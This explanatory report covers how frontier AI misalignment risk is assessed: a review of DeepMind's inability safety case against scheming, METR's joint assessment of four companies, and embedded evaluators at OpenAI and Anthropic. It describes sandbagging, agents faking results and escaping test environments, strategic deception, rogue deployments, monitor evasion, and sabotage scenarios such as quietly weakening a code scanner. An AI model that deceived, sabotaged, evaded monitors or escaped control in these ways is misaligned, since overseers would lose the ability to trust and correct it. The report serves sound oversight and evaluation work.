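Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, which came to about four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Most of the paper's authors belonged to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, which also managed the project. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

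The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield had developed with John Rushby. The team was therefore partly testing a colleague's method, which matters when judging its report that the method worked well.

Assurance 2.0 breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The writer has to link evidence to a claim with an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. Each step also needs a "side-warrant", a reason to think the step is legitimate, for instance that the sub-claims cover every possibility. If a step relies on a known technique, the writer should cite a "theory", which describes the technique and the conditions under which it works.

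In the Fern example, Larch put its trial result directly under the claim that untrained people stay within the limit. Assurance 2.0 would have required Larch to write down why 20 volunteers per group were enough and why they resembled real attackers, and Larch might have noticed the problem while trying. DeepMind also attached its test results directly to its claims, which left similar gaps.

The reviewer then looks for defeaters. The writer has to answer each one or, if some doubt remains, estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible, which suggests that every current one would fail this very high standard. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps they found reflect the state of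 the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would follow the first person to speak. Together, these lists already contained many of the points in the finished review. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety work found more of these points. The team says that if it had been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

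At the end, the team went back to the lists and found a few doubts it had not followed up. One was that the case covers what Gemini can do but not how inclined it is to scheme. Another was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model might be partly able to do it.

### What the claim covers

The reviewers next had to work out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The top-level claim in its argument diagram is that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The reviewers had questions about almost every part of this claim.

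DeepMind does not define "severe harm" in the paper. In other work it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left society to decide where the threshold lies. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society has decided, DeepMind must at least tell readers what scale of harm its case covers. They couldn't continue without a threshold, so they set their own at a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands. They took these figures from New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, and from a British government scale for assessing risks. This was practical, but it meant that six volunteer reviewers chose the acceptability criterion rather than the affected public.

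"Deployment Y" was just as vague. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to internal deployment, which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain Android, Chrome, Search and Google's cloud services. The consequences of a mistake would be very different in a research tool than in a Chrome update.

DeepMind also set the case's duration informally. It expected its argument to cover Gemini's immediate successors for four months. But during that time its staff would be trying to improve abilities on which the argument depended, because agents are more useful when they can understand their setting, plan creatively or guess what another person is thinking. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would show that the case had expired.

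"AI model X" raised the question of what DeepMind had tested, so the reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components. These included the language model, the people who assign and check work, the software that assembles prompts and stores memories, the access controls, the tools, the monitors and the logs. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had tested only the language model.

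That is slightly too strong, because when DeepMind repeated its tests on Gemini 3 Pro, it used extra software that helped the model plan and reflect. Elsewhere, the review says more cautiously that the tests "mainly" examined the model in isolation. The objection still matters because the rest of the system can provide abilities that the model lacks. For example, a model that can't discover which company's servers it runs on may find the answer in its prompt. A model with a long-term memory can also collect such facts over many conversations, while most of DeepMind's tests lasted one session.

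### Routes to harm without a schemer

The reviewers also independently worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm. They recommend doing this before reading the developer's analysis, which might otherwise limit the possibilities reviewers consider.

Some of their routes would only weaken Google's defences. Suppose Gemini, while helping to maintain a program that scans code for security flaws, adds a filter that makes the program skip certain files. The change is small and passes review. Months later, a more capable model finds the unscanned files. Defences could also weaken without any bad intent if engineers came to trust the model and checked less and less of its work.

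Other routes lead directly to harm. In one scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems connected to Google Cloud. The agent changes some settings along with the code, all the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic rises, payment companies, airlines and hospitals lose service. For this to happen, the model must be able to write code. Stealth and situational awareness would help but are not necessary.

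In another scenario, a safety researcher gives an agent too many permissions in a test environment, and the agent steals credentials and establishes itself outside the company. OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments, so the general idea was not far-fetched. The reviewers rated both scenarios "moderately plausible" unless Google had further protections. They did not know what protections Google had, so the rating is better evidence of what DeepMind should have discussed than of the actual danger.

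These routes also helped the reviewers decide how strict to be. Carmakers classify hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how easily someone can prevent it once things start to go wrong. DeepMind was explicitly concerned with severe harm. Exposure could be high if the model worked across Google, and prevention was uncertain because a scheming model would try to avoid detection. The reviewers therefore put the case in the most demanding class, in which an engineer would expect numerical risk targets, a formal study of hazards and several independent kinds of evidence. DeepMind's paper provided none of these. Their absence would be a serious failing in a document that supports a release, but much less so in a research paper that proposes a new kind of test.

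### Twenty defeaters

Two reviewers then checked the logic. Each reviewed one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its paper, including that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that the model might have failed on purpose, and that companies might supervise AI less closely than people because close supervision is expensive.

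DeepMind deserves credit for its ten, though it didn't estimate the risks they posed or explain why it found those risks acceptable. The other ten roughly measure what the outsiders added. Two of them are objections to the word "both" in the first step. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt. A model with awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly if the people around it approved. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind has to show that Gemini lacks both abilities rather than just one, which lowers the figure in the invented example above from 99% to 81%.

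The reviewers also read the two works that DeepMind's paper cites as evidence that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. DeepMind's diagram describes this evidence as "expert consensus". One work supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness but does not specify how much. The other also describes ways for AI to go wrong that need no awareness, such as learning the wrong goal in training. For the claim about human employees, the diagram lists "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an analogy.

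### Are CrowdStrike and Knight Capital fair counter-examples?

DeepMind's bar for stealth depends on the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which humans under that oversight had caused such harm.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Estimated losses in the UK alone were at least $2 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases a single change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

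These accidents are relevant to the claim in DeepMind's diagram, which doesn't mention scheming, though they might not be relevant to a version limited to the schemers DeepMind was worried about. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded the claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a fair counter-example to that assumption, since its employees worked under ordinary oversight and caused enormous damage.

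Most of DeepMind's text makes the narrower claim that Gemini could not cause severe harm *by scheming*. An accident counts against this claim only if we also assume that when a harmful mistake can get through review, a harmful change disguised as a mistake can too. This seems likely, because a saboteur can choose which change to make and when. But people noticed both failures quickly. A model that caused one would probably be investigated, and it would need much more stealth to continue if its plan required months of further sabotage. The accidents therefore suggest that a single very harmful act may need little stealth, but they provide little evidence about a long campaign.

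The size of the losses is also a problem. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold and nobody died, so the incident was not a severe harm by their own definition. The CrowdStrike outage meets that definition but might not count as an incident that significantly harmed humanity. DeepMind is poorly placed to insist on this second point, because it did not specify its own threshold.

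The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. A trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid huge unauthorised bets from his supervisors, which is much closer to scheming than a faulty update is. The reviewers say that this did not take top human-level stealth, but they don't examine how skilled the trader's deception was, and DeepMind could reply that he was one of the rare people with that level of stealth.

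DeepMind could avoid much of this by narrowing its top-level claim to scheming, as the reviewers recommend. It would still have to give evidence that a scheming model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans rather than, say, an ordinary employee's.

### How much the tests prove

Even if the first step were sound, DeepMind would still have to show that Gemini lacked one of the abilities. Gemini did poorly on the tests, but a model might do poorly for many reasons other than lacking the ability.

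One way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable a result would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false)

We multiply our odds before seeing the result by this ratio to get our odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose evaluators test the claim that Gemini lacks basic situational awareness, using a test that it can pass only by editing a configuration file. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the review. A model without awareness would fail 90% of the time, and a model with awareness would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because it uses the tools badly. A failure is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if Gemini lacks awareness. After seeing Gemini fail, someone who had given the claim even odds, or 50%, would move to odds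 of 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

Suppose next that Gemini fails all eleven awareness tests. If the tests were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5¹¹, or about 86, and we could be almost 99% sure that the model lacks awareness. But Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven were variations on the same task, in which the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file. They counted about three distinct tests. With three, the ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and we can be only 77% sure.

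Finally, suppose that a model with awareness would recognise the tests and fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might then fail 90% of the time, the same as a model without awareness. The ratio for each test would be 1, so the probability that the model has awareness would stay at 50% however many tests we run.

The answer therefore ranges from 50% to 99%, depending on numbers that nobody can measure. This is essentially why the reviewers declined to publish probabilities and rated the evidence in words instead. They considered the probabilities highly subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. A precise total would also have hidden the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

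| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on them | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters | Weak support | Weak support |

The two reviewers found this work useful because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they found little direct use for the ratings. Their account of what each test can show is more useful. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided real evidence. In one, the model must cover its tracks after doing something forbidden, and in the other, it must get prohibited content past a monitor. A model could fail a third test, "Strategic Rule Breaking", only because it is bad at planning. The other two measured things such as persuasion as much as stealth.

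### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also built three counter-cases, because a list of 20 defeaters doesn't show which ones matter most. Each counter-case is a structured argument that DeepMind did not justify its conclusion, and it doesn't have to show that Gemini is dangerous.

The first, about relying on tests, combined six objections, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. The most difficult for DeepMind is sandbagging, because a model with some situational awareness might fail a test of situational awareness on purpose. DeepMind could answer that a model without awareness wouldn't know to do this, but that assumes what the tests are supposed to prove. However, the reviewers complain that DeepMind gave no "proof" that sandbagging was absent, and it isn't clear that any company could. METR settled for asking Anthropic to confirm in writing that its model had never appeared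 to fail a test on purpose.

Another of the six objections concerns the limits of testing in general. Safety engineers often want the probability of a failure that could be catastrophic to be around one in a billion. By the 3/n rule from the yearly risk threshold example, showing this would take about three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind reported results from 50 attempts at each challenge for most of its models. A model that never succeeds in 50 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 6%, even if it used its full ability.

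The second counter-case was against DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could switch the model off. AI can also produce far more work than people can review, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's own experiments, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

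In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. Developers keep updating their models, so results for one version may not apply to the next. A model with access to the testing software might interfere with it. Managers under commercial pressure might weaken the safeguards. These concerns are reasonable, but the reviewers' lack of access is most obvious here, because they could establish that the paper had no evidence about Google's procedures or safety culture but not that the procedures were poor.

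### Whether the case affected a release

The reviewers made their best findings using only public documents. Anyone can see that a claim is broader than the argument for it, that nine tests resemble one another or that a cited work doesn't support the sentence that cites it. But the reviewers couldn't find out how Google supervised Gemini, which teams used it or whether it had been sandbagging. In another review, METR's questions led Anthropic to discover that it had given a wrong answer about training. This review couldn't expose an error in that way because nobody at DeepMind had to answer the reviewers' questions.

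The reviewers also could not determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a short public document about the model, cited the safety case. But Google's September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it included no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The reviewers called the documents ambiguous and judged the safety case as if a release depended on it.

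DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro shows more clearly how the company uses the argument, although it concerns a later model. The company again wrote that its misalignment tests had no explicit acceptance criteria. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers chosen by DeepMind found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

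By then, DeepMind had used the argument to explain why a worrying result was tolerable, in a report that also declared the model acceptable for deployment. We don't know whether anyone would have delayed the release without that argument. But the explanation depends on the claim that the model lacks the abilities that matter, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the reviewers found only weak support for that claim.

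In April 2026, Google gave stealth and situational awareness a more formal role in version 3.1 of its framework, which makes them a "tracked capability level", a new category for risks that are significant but less than severe. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk from misalignment. It requires a safety case only at a higher, critical level, which it defines by a model's ability to do AI research. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable on the grounds that it should lack the necessary abilities. This is another inability argument, so the reviewers' doubts about the tests now apply to the rule Google uses to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. Google published this version ten days before the date on the review, and the reviewers do not claim to have influenced it.

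### DeepMind's side

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Its other documents suggest what it might say.

DeepMind could say that the reviewers held an early research paper to the standards used for nuclear plants or aircraft. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it called misalignment "a nascent area of research" and said it expected its approach to change substantially. It also described its tests of a model's ability to do AI research as the more mature way to manage this risk, so the safety case was never its only protection.

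DeepMind also had outside evidence that its conclusion was right, at least for the later model. Testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. It did better than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complicated tasks with many steps. The testers judged that it probably could not cause a catastrophe this way on its own while working inside the company. As with Anthropic's survey of its employees, DeepMind's conclusion may have been true even though its argument was weak.

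This defence weakens as the models improve. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, DeepMind reported gains in the area of AI research and misalignment when it released the model, but said it was too inconsistent to reach the relevant level. The safety case also left out the model's inclinations, and questions about them have become more pressing. A reader commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* cited its finding that Gemini 3.1 produced more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5. The reader asked whether the newer model was less well aligned or just better at spotting opportunities, which DeepMind can't determine from a safety case based on inability.

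### The case for publishing safety cases

The reviewers mainly ask developers to publish their safety cases. Because DeepMind published its own, six people it had not selected could examine its reasoning, and other researchers can check whether the six were right. DeepMind could comment on the draft review, but there is no sign that it could stop publication, whereas Anthropic could have stopped publication of two of METR's reviews.

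Barrett and colleagues ask developers to make clear what a published safety case is for by specifying the decision it supports, the exact version of the system, and who will use that system and for what. They also want to know which parts of the argument the developer considers weakest, what evidence would overturn it and which changes would invalidate it. For tests, they ask for the full design, the reasons for each threshold and any steps taken against sandbagging. DeepMind had acknowledged some of these weaknesses, calling some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", but the reviewers wanted such problems fixed before anyone relied on the results.

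The reviewers accept that companies have to keep some things secret, such as the details of their monitors. In that case, they say, the company should at least reveal that the hidden evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers if possible. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the argument is incomplete or part of it is being kept from them. The reviewers had this problem throughout. For example, they did not know whether DeepMind had studied hazards systematically and kept the study private, or had never done one.

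They also recommend that the company, not named employees, sign a safety case that supports a decision. People can criticize a company's document more easily than a colleague's, and the company is responsible for the release. They want developers to answer criticism in several rounds, which DeepMind did not do here. But one round took three months, and companies release models quickly. By the time the review appeared, DeepMind had released Gemini 3 Pro, and the four months it had expected its original argument to hold had long passed.

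The reviewers worried that criticism like theirs might discourage companies from publishing. DeepMind explained its reasoning more openly than most of its competitors, and the reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters in response. Outsiders could not have compiled such a list for a company that published nothing. Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier Safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results of its evaluations, but Mowshowitz found only a quick summary without details for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six outsiders working one day a week could do much less with that summary than with the May 2025 paper.

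## METR's joint assessment of four AI companies

In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information, and METR wrote its own argument about the risk from AI agents working inside these companies. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer without someone directing each step. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it instead graded an argument that Anthropic had written. The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on 19 May.

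METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from the previous autumn, sets out the plan. METR wanted to assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. The assessments would address loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. METR had assessed this risk for GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, and wanted to do the same for every leading developer.

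### Why METR wrote its own argument

A reviewer who grades a developer's safety case mostly answers questions that the developer chose. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks those questions are not good enough yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her own views, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to spend less effort checking safety cases and more effort producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. In the Fern example, the assessor might test for dangers that Larch had not considered.

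This approach gives up one of the main advantages of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to bear the burden of showing that its system is safe. If METR writes the argument, the developer doesn't have to commit to a top-level claim or an acceptability criterion that others could later hold it to. METR also does work that the company would otherwise have to do. A company could still write its own safety case alongside METR's report, and readers could learn a lot from comparing the two.

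Cotra says that METR and other assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check whether their conclusions follow. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly assessor. But it works only if the companies let assessors publish the evidence.

### Assessing companies on a schedule

Most outside testing of AI models happens around a public release. For misalignment this can be too late, because a company's staff may have been using the model for months. The danger also depends on things that a test of one model does not cover, such as how many agents the company runs and how well it monitors them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of a single model at release.

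The drawback of assessing companies on a schedule, rather than before each launch, is that no decision has to wait for the result. A reviewer who must finish before a launch might be able to delay it. METR's report came out nine weeks after the assessment period ended, when the companies may already have been using stronger agents. METR's June account of the project lists the findings but no changes that the companies made because of them.

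### From private access to a public report

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, which companies often hide from customers. It also supplied information about what its models could do, how fast they were improving, and how its staff used and monitored them.

METR next prepared a private report for each company. Each company reviewed its non-public information and decided what METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft, which it described as a notice and not a request for approval. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

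The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR centred its argument on what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence around whether the agents had the means and motive to start one, and whether the companies' safeguards would have left them an opportunity.

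To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

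The evidence on motive came mostly from real misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or breaking out of a test environment. METR rated them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to hide this. The incidents came from published documents, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies. METR gave little weight to artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model, which was sensible since it was unsure whether Opus 4.6 could recognise them.

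METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is limited reassurance, since METR could only count incidents that someone had noticed and was willing to report.

To assess opportunity, METR looked at whether the companies would catch a misbehaving agent. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor reading it had a good chance of finding a harmful plan. METR relied partly on the companies' accounts of how they had built the models, and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A company can still put training pressure on the reasoning by mistake, as Anthropic's corrected answer to METR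 had suggested in 2025.

The monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. In the most direct test, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitors. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately from the pilot. The researcher got past some of them, although METR thought the models of the time would have found this very hard.

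METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR's reassurance about large or durable rogue deployments depends on agents lacking the means, because METR could not rule out motive or opportunity. It is therefore an inability argument, like DeepMind's. METR had more varied evidence than DeepMind, but its conclusion will also stop holding as models improve, as METR itself said. It expected agents to become capable of more robust rogue deployments within months.

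That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The attack fits the pattern METR had described, in which agents given a hard task go far beyond what anyone allowed. It doesn't show that METR's forecast was right, because breaking into another company is different from setting up a lasting rogue deployment.

### What the companies could keep out

The companies had no right to approve or veto the joint report. This was an improvement on METR's two reviews of Anthropic earlier in 2026, which Anthropic could have blocked. But METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and disclosed several reasons why.

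A company could leave for any reason until it approved non-public information for inclusion in the report, and METR would not announce that it had left. A company that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that companies had removed some interesting details without any note in the text.

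Redactions that seem minor individually can matter together. If a company deleted ten anecdotes about agents ignoring instructions, METR might reasonably decide that none of them affected its conclusion, but a reader who had seen all ten might be much more worried. However, not every redaction may have made the companies look safer, because a company protecting its trade secrets might also delete details that make it look good, such as a clever monitoring method.

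METR also held back some of its own unflattering claims about the companies when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. As a result, readers can learn from the report that monitors vary in quality, but an employee, customer or regulator who wanted to press the company with the worst monitors to improve could not tell which company that was.

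### How silent exit misleads readers

Companies in this pilot could leave after METR had shared its private findings with them, and a company has more reason to leave a review that is going badly.

Suppose ten companies join an assessment and four of them have a serious hole in their safeguards. Two of those four expect a bad finding and leave. The final report covers the remaining eight companies, two of which have such a hole. A reader would conclude that the problem affects 25% of companies, when the true figure is 40%.

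Most of the damage here comes from not reporting that companies left. If readers knew that ten companies had started and two had left, they would know that the share with the problem was uncertain, somewhere between two and four of the ten (20% to 40%). An assessor could publish the number of companies that started without naming the ones that left, but this may not protect those companies much, because there are so few frontier developers that people would probably guess which ones they were.

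METR's report names only the four companies that stayed in the joint pilot. Companies could leave in secret, so the list would look the same if a fifth had joined and left. METR also names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but gives no date. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot, so this is not evidence that it left the joint one, though the list of participants can't rule that out.

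METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. If a company with worse safeguards had silently left the assessment, the first finding would still hold for the companies that remained, but the company that left could be an exception to the second. So readers can be fairly confident that silent exit did not exaggerate the danger, but the second finding may not hold for companies that METR does not name.

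The option to leave may also have mattered for the companies that stayed, even if none of them threatened to use it. METR knew that a company could withdraw and take its private information with it, so METR had a reason to avoid disputes until the company had approved its disclosures.

### The need to stay on good terms

METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses the companies' models for free. Refusing this money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for permission to examine them from the inside. In a comment on METR's summary, one reader wrote that the assessor needs the relationship more than the company needs the assessment.

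Even an honest assessor would have reason to be diplomatic. Suppose publishing an unflattering claim would be worth 1 unit to the public and next year's assessment would be worth 100. If publishing the claim raises the chance that the company refuses that assessment by more than 1 percentage point, METR does more good in expectation by leaving the claim out. The same calculation applies to each small claim, and although each omission may be justified, together they make the company look better than it is.

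METR limited this problem by leaving out only claims that were both hard to defend and of little relevance. That rule is reasonable if it applies equally to praise, but METR describes applying it only to unflattering claims. It had less reason to leave out shaky favourable claims, since they would not have put its access at risk. METR also had to judge what was relevant while worrying about its relationship with the companies, and it admits that the relationship affected such decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

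METR accepted these terms because its work depends on strong working relationships and because the companies were trying a process with no established template. METR said the companies had given it more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. It stood by its conclusions, but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

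I think this was a reasonable compromise for a first attempt. If the companies couldn't have withdrawn silently, one or more might have refused to join, and the public would have learned less. Besides being diplomatic, avoiding comparisons protected companies that gave METR more access. Anthropic let a METR researcher test its monitors from inside the company, so METR had unusually direct evidence of their weaknesses. A ranking could have penalized Anthropic for allowing this and favored companies that had shown METR less. But these reasons become weaker once the process is no longer new.

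By October, METR had also proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### No second joint report yet

METR had tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but as of 20 November there was no sign that it had. On that date, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed two risk assessment exercises, the February to March pilot and another from August to October. The second appears to be METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which involved no other company.

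METR was still working on the subject. Also on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but these covered public models. METR had also begun working inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. This could reveal much more about one company than the pilot did, but it can't replace a joint assessment of what several companies' internal agents could do during the same period. METR's list showed no newer assessment of Google's or Meta's internal agents than the one that ended in March.

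## Assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as an employee. These embedded assessors spend weeks or months at a company, using its internal systems and talking to its staff. Anthropic said the assessors would be able to observe training and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

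The two companies also made promises about publication. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Later that month Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes a commitment to independent outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies joined voluntarily and the accord does not specify how the audits should work. Each company could therefore still choose its own assessors and negotiate their terms more freely than if a law required the audits.

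### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders had worked with OpenAI before these pledges, under tighter restrictions. In November 2025, OpenAI said that outsiders evaluated its models for dangerous abilities and reviewed its test methods, and that specialists tried a model on tasks from their own field. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary that METR published (METR, 2026).

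From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Both researchers had escorts on site and used computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

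After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

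Embedded assessors will probably need AI tools, since no small team can read everything a large AI company produces. How far they can trust the results depends on how much time they have to check them. Suppose three people have six days to find out how often a company's agents tried to escape oversight, and 20 of the company's 50,000 transcripts contain an attempt. An AI tool flags 80% of the transcripts that contain an attempt and 1% of those that don't. It flags about 516 transcripts, only 16 of which contain a real attempt, and misses 4 that do.

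Checking the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each takes 86 of the team's 144 working hours. The team can use the remaining 58 hours to read about 350 of the transcripts that the tool passed as harmless. If they find no escape attempts there, they can conclude from the 3/n rule that the tool probably missed attempts in fewer than about 0.9% of the unflagged transcripts, which could still be more than 400 attempts. To lower that upper limit to 20 attempts, they would have to read about 7,400 unflagged transcripts, which would take six people about five weeks. They could also plant transcripts with known escape attempts and count how many the tool catches. This is much quicker, but the planted attempts may be easier to spot than real ones.

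### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. The details of what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings were still undecided.

A month later, Anthropic gave METR much more definite terms. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

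Earlier in the year, Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews, but it has since given up its veto over what METR writes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had to revise its earlier verdict on this subject after finding that its filters had been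 off for contractors. If SecureBio found another such lapse, Anthropic could stop it from publishing the finding. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

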